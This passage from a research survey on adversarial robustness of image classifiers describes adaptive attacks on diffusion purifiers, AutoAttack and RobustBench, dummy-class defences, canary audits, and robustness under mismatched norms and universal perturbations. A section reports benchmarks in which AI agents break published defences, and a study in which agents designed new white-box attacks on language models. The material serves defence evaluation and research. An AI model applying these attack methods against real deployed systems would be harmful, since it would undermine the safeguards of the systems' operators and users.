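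They also tested the original attack without having to devise a stronger one. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack on the retrained network. It found only 60% of these examples, so it was too weak to support any claim about the defence.

The first version of the attack also had a bug. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the budget. One of the defence's designers found the bug. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but the bug shows why it is worth saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

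### Purifying images with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, adds enough noise to an input to drown out a perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying the result. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255.

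DiffPure is random and loops through many steps, and computing the exact gradient through all of them normally takes far too much memory, so its designers tested it with approximate gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used PGD with EOT and full gradients, and accuracy fell to 46.84%.

Checkpointing solves the memory problem fairly simply. The attacker stores only the image after each denoising step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, got 45.69% this way, close to the 2023 estimate. A purifier based on an older kind of generative model kept only 7.84%.

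Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report faults in every earlier implementation they examined, such as rounding that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. The clearest case is MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Standard software ignores gradients through that guidance unless someone enables them. When the attack included those gradients, accuracy fell from 92.67% to 25.78%, even when the defence purified each image 128 times and took a majority vote.

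What counts as a successful attack on a random defence is disputed. Suppose the defence misclassifies an image in 5% of purifications. A single test will probably show the image as safe, and so will a majority vote, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 40% chance of at least one success. These are results for DiffPure and similar purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though the classifiers and attacks differ:

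| Test | What the attack must fool | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One random purification | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | The average of 50 | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | A majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any one of 10 | 17.19% |

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, removed the randomness by using the same random numbers in the attack and the test. Accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. They argue that EOT doesn't solve the problem of randomness, because it attacks the average of many purifiers, while each image is tested on only one. The EOT perturbation had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best perturbation for a particular set of random numbers.

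Their test gives the attacker more knowledge than Athalye and colleagues did, because it lets the attacker know which random numbers the defence will draw. A real attacker would know only how the defence draws them. The 23.7% is therefore best read as the protection that purification gives without secret randomness. That protection seems real. With the random numbers fixed, purification shrank the region around an image to about a quarter of its radius, so a perturbation had less effect on what the classifier received. But purification did not restore the clean images, and its outputs were on average more than three times as far from them as the attacked images were.

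Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which added noise hides less well. It cut DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with majority voting. The attack limits how different the image looks instead of using an ℓ∞ budget, so the result doesn't contradict claims of robustness at 8/255. An adversarially trained network did no better against it. *TARO* (2026) reports that a newer diffusion purifier resists this attack much better than the standard ones, which scored 0.0%, but so far that evidence comes from the purifier's designers.

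### Can AI agents break defences?

If breaking a defence is mostly careful use of known techniques, an AI system might be able to do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests this on defences from published research code and on simplified versions written as exercises for students. An AI agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these examples falls below half its clean accuracy.

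| Attacker | Exercise versions broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) shows where agents got stuck. It contained 51 real implementations of defences and split each attack into four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on real code at the time, got 31 defences to run in the required form, computed gradients for 22, and built a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. Old software and obfuscated gradients were both obstacles. When the gradients existed but were no use for the attack, the agent never found the right fix.

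Those scores are probably out of date. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help designed new white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without access to a library of earlier attacks, so they too were mostly building on known techniques.

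## How is robust accuracy measured, and how much do stronger attacks lower it?

An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence, so researchers comparing dozens of networks also need a standard attack that runs on all of them. For several years researchers mostly used PGD, which can make a network look more robust than it is. Mehouachi and Jabari measured 51.31% robust accuracy for their fast training method under 50-step PGD, but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

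Croce and Hein blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, so they replaced both in AutoAttack, which they introduced in 2020.

### Auto-PGD: when to halve the step

PGD with a fixed step size soon stops making progress. Croce and Hein ran it with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at extremely small step sizes, which didn't give better final results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

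Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed set, and shortens them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the total number of steps. With 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

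After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found. It also uses momentum, adding a quarter of the previous move to each new one.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the label was wrong for δ between 0.3 and 0.5, and steps of 0.6 from zero alternated between 0 and 0.6 forever. Only every other step raises the loss, so Auto-PGD's rule halves the step to 0.3 and restarts from 0.6, the better of the two points. Without momentum, the search then alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. The rule halves the step again, to 0.15, and restarts from 0.3, so the next step lands on 0.45, where the label is wrong.

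### A loss that doesn't depend on scale

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss compares each wrong class's logit with the correct one and weights the result by the wrong class's probability:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x\,(z_i - z_y)$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, the wrong classes' probabilities are all close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes. For the cat image, with logits 4, 2 and 1, these probabilities add up to 0.156. Multiplying every logit by ten would shrink that sum to about two billionths without changing the label the network gives any image. If the logits were slightly larger still, the computer would round the gradient to zero, as happened with defensive distillation.

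One CIFAR-10 network from 2019 had this problem even though no one had set a temperature. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, but the four attacks in AutoAttack together lowered it to 40.22%.

Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i \;-\; z_y}{z_{\text{highest}} \;-\; z_{\text{third}}}$$

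The denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest. For the cat, the loss is (2 − 4)/(4 − 1), or −0.67. With every logit multiplied by ten, it is (20 − 40)/(40 − 10), which is still −0.67, because the factor of ten cancels. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss is positive only when a wrong class has the highest logit, as in the attacked picture with logits of 2.5, 3 and 1, where it is 0.25.

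To separate the two improvements, Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness with each loss. The fixed-step column shows PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, the best of six fixed-step versions. The figures are average robust accuracies, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Loss | Fixed steps | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit gap, as in Carlini-Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
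| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Cross-entropy was evidently the bigger problem. Replacing it lowered average robust accuracy by more than four points, while automatic step sizes lowered it by one or two. The plain logit gap did almost as well as DLR on average, but on individual networks it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

### How AutoAttack combines four attacks

AutoAttack runs these attacks in order:

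1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB, the minimum-distance attack, aimed at nine wrong classes in the same way.
4. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

Each of the four attacks runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The settings are the same for every network, so a defence's designers can't weaken the test by choosing a bad step size.

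Croce and Hein compared each attack's result with that of the best attack on the same network, and found that each attack did badly on at least one network. The largest gap was under 12 points for the DLR attack, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for the cross-entropy attack.

### What AutoAttack found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks, most of them from papers at leading conferences. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for 8. The designers of the one exception had tested it using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. They reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%.

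The results for three CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 show how differently defences can respond:

| | Mądry and colleagues | Wang and Zhang | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.14% | 92.80% | 93.52% |
| Reported robust accuracy | 47.04% | 58.6% | 31.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 59.09% | 89.48% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 33.61% | 0.00% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 31.19% | 0.00% |
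| Square Attack | 53.10% | 64.22% | 35.82% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 29.35% | 0.00% |

For the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, and combining all four attacks barely lowers the result.

By contrast, Pang and colleagues' network would have seemed the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study if tested only with the cross-entropy attack, but it had no measurable robustness. It is probably the version of their defence without adversarial training. Their other entry had 43.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

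Wang and Zhang's network did use a form of adversarial training, and AutoAttack halved its reported robust accuracy. AutoAttack also lowered the figures for four similar networks: a second one from Wang and Zhang (66.9% to 26.93%) and three trained with feature scattering (60.6% to 36.64%), adversarial interpolation (68.7% to 36.45%) and sensible adversarial learning (57.23% to 34.22%). All five had higher reported robust and clean accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' older network, but were less robust than it under AutoAttack.

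The feature-scattering network's robust accuracy was 64.42% when Auto-PGD used the cross-entropy loss, 48.96% with the DLR loss and 37.29% when the DLR attack targeted nine classes in turn. Its apparent robustness probably came from learning to resist perturbations like those used in training, while others within the same budget still worked. FGSM training can fail in the same way, though these five networks kept some real robustness. Adversarial training therefore needs the same independent testing as any other defence.

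### RobustBench's rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings allow perturbations of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and CIFAR-10 also has a ranking with a limit of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The ImageNet ranking has an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

The rules exclude three kinds of defence:

- networks whose gradients are mostly zero, for example because they round their inputs
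- networks that behave randomly
- networks that run an optimisation loop while classifying an image.

These correspond roughly to the shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described. Croce and colleagues argue that such features usually make attacks harder without making a network much more robust, and that no standard attack handles them reliably. They accept that excluding defenses with these features may bias the ranking. For example, the ranking leaves out purification with diffusion models, even though some of the protection it provides seems to be real.

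To enter a network on the leaderboard, designers must have a public paper and share the network's weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Designers can enter a network temporarily without sharing its weights, but the result is then marked as unverified. If another attack gives a lower figure, the leaderboard shows that too. For the top three CIFAR-10 networks in 2021, extra attacks had lowered the AutoAttack result by at most 0.06 points.

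According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the main CIFAR-10 ranking has 98 networks published between 2018 and 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms that AutoAttack is still the usual test of robust accuracy.

### Defences that fit the test

When a test is fixed, designers may tailor their defences to pass it, even unintentionally. One safeguard in RobustBench is that AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Such a drop is one sign of masked gradients.

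The idea for the warning came from a k-winners-take-all network, the defence that deliberately makes the loss jump. Its designers had reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the figure to 7.40%. Even that was too high, because Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the robust accuracy of a network of this type to nearly zero with an attack designed for it.

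A newer defence, studied in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), evades AutoAttack without making gradients useless. It adds a "dummy" class for each real one, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. Training teaches the network to label clean cat images "cat" and attacked ones "dummy cat", and the defence converts both labels to "cat".

AutoAttack's objective is to push the logit for "cat" below the highest other logit. Raising the logit for "dummy cat" is usually the easiest way to do this, but it doesn't change the final output. Suppose the logits for cat, dummy cat and dog are 4, 3 and 1. Moving them to 2, 5 and 1 meets the objective, but the defence still outputs "cat". To change the output, the attacker has to get "dog" above both of the others.

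Yu and colleagues therefore built an attack that lowers the real and dummy logits together, giving more weight to whichever is higher. It reduced the robust accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%, well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which has no dummy classes. RobustBench's three exclusions don't cover dummy-class networks, because they are deterministic, have usable gradients and need no optimisation loop.

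Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52% of images, while their own adaptive attack succeeded on more than 85%. Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

### Stronger individual attacks

AutoAttack is also slow. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, developed a single attack that comes close to its results in much less time. Their probability margin attack maximises

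$$L = \max_{i\neq y} p_i - p_y$$

which is the highest wrong probability minus the correct one. For the cat, this is 0.114 − 0.844, or −0.73. In the first 25 of 100 steps, the attack works on only one of the two terms, which helps it explore, and then it switches to the full margin. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks smoothly towards zero.

This choice of loss is surprising because Carlini and Wagner's attack often failed when it used the gap between probabilities, which hardly changes when a network is very confident. But Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness are underconfident, which probably explains why the probability margin works on them. The margin would work less well on a network with inflated logits, since multiplying the cat's logits by ten also makes the margin's gradient nearly vanish. Xie and colleagues ran their main comparisons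 on adversarially trained networks from the top of RobustBench's rankings, so these results don't establish how well the attack works against other kinds of defence.

On those 29 networks, the probability margin attack always came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack and slightly beat it on two. On 10,000 images and one large network, it took 718 seconds, while AutoAttack took 22,328. Combined with the targeted form of Auto-PGD, it was stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, and took a quarter of the time.

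Xie and colleagues also combined 17 attacks against the top ten CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy was less than 0.2 points below the AutoAttack result for nine of the networks and 0.99 points below it for the tenth. This is fairly good evidence that, for leading adversarially trained networks, the AutoAttack figures are close to the lowest that such attacks can produce. But all 17 attacks follow gradients, and most are variants of PGD.

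The choice of images made a much larger difference. Xie and colleagues collected a million captioned pictures from the web and measured how often an attack failed to change a network's original prediction. For the top five ImageNet networks, the figure fell from above 59% on ImageNet's test images to below 19% on the new pictures. Many of these pictures probably show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the predictions may have been low-confidence and easy to change. The result suggests that a leaderboard score may not carry over to other pictures, although it doesn't measure robust accuracy, which requires a correct label.

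### Is AutoAttack the right yardstick?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong. It changes images so much that simple detectors catch almost all of its adversarial examples, so the attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This objection is reasonable for attackers who don't know about the detector, but those who do can aim to fool both the detector and the network, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they defeated the detector in *The Odds are Odd*.

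Scionis and colleagues object to AutoAttack's single budget, and also that its result doesn't show how far it is from the worst case, so a high score can mean a strong defence or a weak attack. They also object that it uses a fixed amount of computation, so researchers can't run a rough version when computing time is short or use extra time to get a better estimate.

An alternative to ranking networks at a single perturbation budget ε is to find the most robust network at each budget and measure how far every other network falls below it over the whole range. This gives each network one score without anyone choosing ε. But the score depends on which networks are compared, so adding a network can change the others' scores.

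Researchers already run shortened versions of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses 40 steps instead of 100, which gives robust accuracies about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. This difference is harmless when every network in a comparison is tested the same way, but it is larger than the improvement some new attacks offer over AutoAttack.

AutoAttack is also a poor way to rank networks without adversarial training, because it reduces the accuracy of most of them to almost zero. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet networks using the weaker attacks FGSM and PGD instead. They took the geometric mean of each network's accuracy under the two attacks and divided it by its clean accuracy. They report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. Their measure can show which of two ordinary networks keeps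 more of its accuracy under these weaker attacks, but it isn't a good estimate of worst-case accuracy.

Some newer work checks whether the tests themselves are reliable. *Auto-ART* (2026) looks for signs of gradient masking in a network, then attacks it under several norms. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against relying on ready-made attack code without validating it first.

### Auditing with planted training images

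All of these methods attack ordinary test images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, proposed planting images in the training set that are likely to expose a network's weakest points. They call these images canaries, a term they take from research on data privacy. The audit works as follows:

1. Train a reference network on the normal data and use it to find the training images that seem easiest to attack. The score for each image is its logit margin minus ε‖∇ₓm‖₁, where m is the margin. This is the exact worst case for a linear model.
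2. Change the label of each chosen image to the class that the reference network considers the most likely wrong answer. Leave the image itself unchanged.
3. Train a new network on this data with the defence under test, and keep the canaries whose wrong label it has learned.
4. Run 20-step PGD on those canaries to see whether a perturbation within the budget brings back the original label.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 1% of the training images as canaries. MART is a form of adversarial training that puts more weight on images the network gets wrong.

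| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

With PGD training, a perturbation of half the budget was already enough to reverse 61.13% of the learned canaries.

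Jung and Szyller conclude that ordinary tests miss serious weaknesses, but their comparison favours that result. A canary might be a picture of a cat that the network has had to memorise as a dog, even though the training set contains thousands of correctly labelled cats. An attack should be able to change that answer back to "cat" more easily than it could change a correct answer to a wrong one. The high rates show that adversarial training protects memorised exceptions poorly, not that 91% of any group of normal images is vulnerable.

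The differences between the methods are also less clear than they appear in the last column, which covers only the canaries that each network learned. Of all the canaries, about 61% were both learned and reversed with PGD training, and about 63% with TRADES. The PGD-trained network may have failed to learn many of the canaries that would have been hardest to reverse.

An audit also requires training the network again with the canaries included, so an outsider can't run one on a finished network. But it can look for weak spots in defences that come with a proof. Jung and Szyller tried it on randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of an image and gives each image a radius within which the answer should stay the same. No attack reversed a canary inside its radius, but the radius averaged 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images.

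## What happens when the attacker leaves the set of perturbations used in training?

Most of the robust accuracies reported so far were measured against attacks that use the same norm and budget as training. The min-max objective lowers the loss only for perturbations within those limits and does not bound the loss just outside them. Experiments are needed to measure how much robustness carries over to larger perturbations or other kinds.

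### A larger budget

Durgule trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing, and attacked them with 20-step PGD at two ℓ∞ budgets:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

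Doubling the attacker's budget removed nearly all the robustness of the network trained at 0.1. The network trained at 0.2 still classified 68.24% of the images correctly, so the larger perturbations hadn't made the task impossible.

The last row shows that robustness transfers to smaller budgets, contrary to Durgule's conclusion that it doesn't transfer across budgets. It must, because every perturbation allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 did slightly better at 0.1 than the one trained for that budget, and lost only 1.6 points of clean accuracy. These results come from one small network design and one attack, so they don't establish that training at a larger budget is usually such a good tradeoff.

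Mądry and colleagues saw a similar collapse on MNIST, where their network, trained at ε = 0.3, lost much of its accuracy once the budget went slightly above 0.3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell more smoothly beyond the training budget. They suspect that the MNIST network's threshold filters, which set low pixel values to zero, had adapted to the exact training budget.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate values for these filters in one of the MNIST networks. For a pixel value x, the strongest filter computes

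$$1.34\,\max(x-0.3,\;0)$$

An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, where the filter still outputs 0, or lower a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, where it outputs 0.54. Black and white therefore remain easy to tell apart. With a budget of 0.4, the filter outputs 0.13 for the black pixel and 0.40 for the white one. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so the larger budget lets hundreds of pixels that had no effect on the filter's output affect it.

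### Another norm

The same filters explain why this kind of network seemed to resist ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and an ℓ2 budget of 2 allow quite different changes to an MNIST image. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 8.4, far over the ℓ2 budget. Turning four black pixels white produces one with a length of exactly 2, but it breaks the ℓ∞ limit, so training on the ℓ∞ set never includes such an image.

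Tramèr and Boneh attacked three MNIST networks at an ℓ2 budget of 2, using 1,000 test images:

| Attack | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training | ℓ2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| Boundary Attack | 31.0% | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| Worst of the three for each image | 8.5% | 11.3% | 71.8% |

When tested with PGD, the ℓ∞-trained network looked more robust to ℓ2 attacks than the network trained on ℓ2 attacks. But the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%. Against all three attacks combined, it was hardly better than the ordinary network.

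PGD fails here because a black pixel is so far below the threshold that changing it slightly leaves the filter's output at zero. The gradient therefore doesn't reflect the large effect of raising the pixel past 0.3. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the threshold, so for that attacker the loss really is flat. The gradients are useful in the norm used for training, but they mislead an attacker using a norm that allows larger changes to individual pixels.

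On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found that robustness failed to carry over between norms even without such masking. They trained a network at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and tested it in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, with a budget large enough to change seven of the 3,072 colour values from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks and 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks, and gradient attacks caused most of the drop. A network trained on ℓ1 attacks did better outside its own norm, with 66.2% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and 53.4% under ℓ∞ attacks.

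### Rotations and translations

People barely notice when an image shifts by one pixel, but the shift can turn black pixels white along a sharp edge. The ℓ∞ size of that change can be close to 1, so small ℓ∞ budgets exclude it.

Tramèr and Boneh's attack needs no gradient. It tries a full set of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, and keeps any that changes the label. On CIFAR-10 it reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.7% to 5.9%. The ℓ∞-trained network had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but 8.7% when the attacker could choose either ℓ∞ noise or a rotation and shift for each image. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

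### Attacks nobody trained for

A defender who knows about rotations can train on them. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, ask how a network copes with changes that its designers never considered. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has since grown to cover much newer networks. It forbids training on the test attacks and averages accuracy over eight of them:

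- Wood overlays a pattern of rings like wood grain.
- Glitch greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
- JPEG perturbs the compressed version of the image and then decompresses it.
- Gabor covers parts of the image with patterned noise.
- Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons.
- Pixel averages the colours within blocks, so the image looks coarse.
- Elastic warps the image.
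- Snow adds snowflakes.

Each attack runs PGD on the settings of the effect instead of on the pixels. For Snow, the settings are the brightness of each flake, and the attacker looks for the pattern that raises the loss most within a brightness limit. Kaufmann and colleagues tested with human participants whether the changed images still showed the same things.

These are some of the results. The ℓ∞ column gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255, and the training budgets are in brackets.

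| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training (5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

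Adversarial training helps only a little against attacks it didn't include. A large modern network with no resistance to ℓ∞ PGD was more robust to the unforeseen attacks than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. DINOv2 scored best because of large-scale pretraining without labels, which wasn't designed as a defence.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training as a baseline because the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 averaged 13.9% accuracy across eight attacks, while the ℓ∞-trained one averaged 10.0%. That difference comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the ℓ2-trained model was 39.7% accurate and the ℓ∞-trained model 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they averaged 10.2% and 10.4%, respectively.

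Some training methods protect against a wider range of attacks. Perceptual adversarial training replaces the pixel norm with an estimate of how different two images look to a person, computed from a classifier's hidden layers. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, its accuracy under the unforeseen attacks was 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best model trained with a pixel norm. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training at 8/255 with PixMix, which augments the training images without running an attack. Accuracy under the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark rose from 41.4% to 47.4%, and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%.

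### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation departs from the training attack in a different way, because the attacker has to use the same δ on every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build one as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation of zero and a set of sample images.
2. Add the current perturbation to the next image. If the label changes, go on to another image.
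3. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find a small further change that takes this image across the boundary, and add that change to the perturbation.
4. Project the perturbation back into the budget.
5. Keep going through the images until the perturbation changes enough of their labels.

A perturbation computed from 10,000 sample images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 out of 255, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new ImageNet images, depending on the network. Even with 500 sample images, fewer than one per class, the perturbation changed over 30% of labels on one network. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on each of five other networks. The networks assigned most of the changed images to a few "dominant" classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues think occupy large regions of the space of images.

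An attacker could put such a pattern on a transparent sticker over a camera lens, with no need to know what the camera will see. But anyone who can compute a fresh perturbation for each image has more freedom. Suppose two images each have one adjustable number, with a budget of 1. The first gets a wrong label when δ is above 0.5, and the second when δ is below −0.5. A single-example attacker can fool the network on both images, whereas any one value of δ fools it on at most one of them. In general,

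$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

because the single-example attacker on the right could always choose the universal perturbation for every image. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, point out that adversarial training therefore reduces an upper bound on the damage a universal perturbation can do, provided that its inner search comes close to the worst case.

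Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| FGSM | 91.42% | 51.0% |
| PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Universal perturbation | 93.50% | 91.8% |

PGD training almost completely stops universal perturbations at this budget. The universal perturbation lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by about one point, while PGD attacks on individual examples roughly halve the accuracy of such networks. FGSM training protects much less, as one would expect if its inner search misses the worst perturbations.

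This protection depends on the training and attack budgets matching. On ImageNet, universal attacks commonly use a budget of 10/255, and Shafahi and colleagues report that single-example training isn't feasible with perturbations that large. A network trained at 4/255 and attacked at 10/255 is also subject to the budget mismatch described earlier.

Training directly on universal perturbations lowers clean accuracy less, but a fixed collection of them isn't enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network further on ten precomputed universal perturbations, and a newly computed one still changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7%. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep one perturbation and update it after every batch, along with the weights. They also cap the loss for each image, because otherwise the attack could raise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong on a few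 images instead of slightly wrong on many.

Mummadi and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each small group of images in a batch. With groups of one, this is ordinary adversarial training, and larger groups bring it closer to training against a single perturbation for all images. On part of ImageNet, universal perturbations had to be about three times as large to defeat the trained network, and clean accuracy fell by at most 5%.

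Patches are harder to defend against, and including them in training isn't always enough. A patch attacker can change the pixels in one small area as much as they like, and a universal patch has to work on many images. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) reports that single-example and universal adversarial training gave worthwhile robustness against universal perturbations when they trained on perturbations, but no improvement against universal patches when they trained on patches.

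### Training on several kinds of perturbation

The obvious repair is to train on every kind of change the defender cares about. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions. For each training image, both run one attack per perturbation type. The "average" version trains on all the results, and the "max" version trains only on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k\;\max_{\delta\in S_k}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

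Each Sₖ is one set of allowed perturbations. The max version matches an attacker who picks the most damaging type of perturbation for each image. In either version, the computation needed for the attacks grows in proportion to the number of types.

In the table, the attacker can choose any of the listed types for each image. The last column gives a ceiling, which is the lowest accuracy among separate networks, each trained and tested against one of the types.

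| Dataset and attacks | Best network trained on one type | Max training | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 6.8% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 0.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 53.1% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
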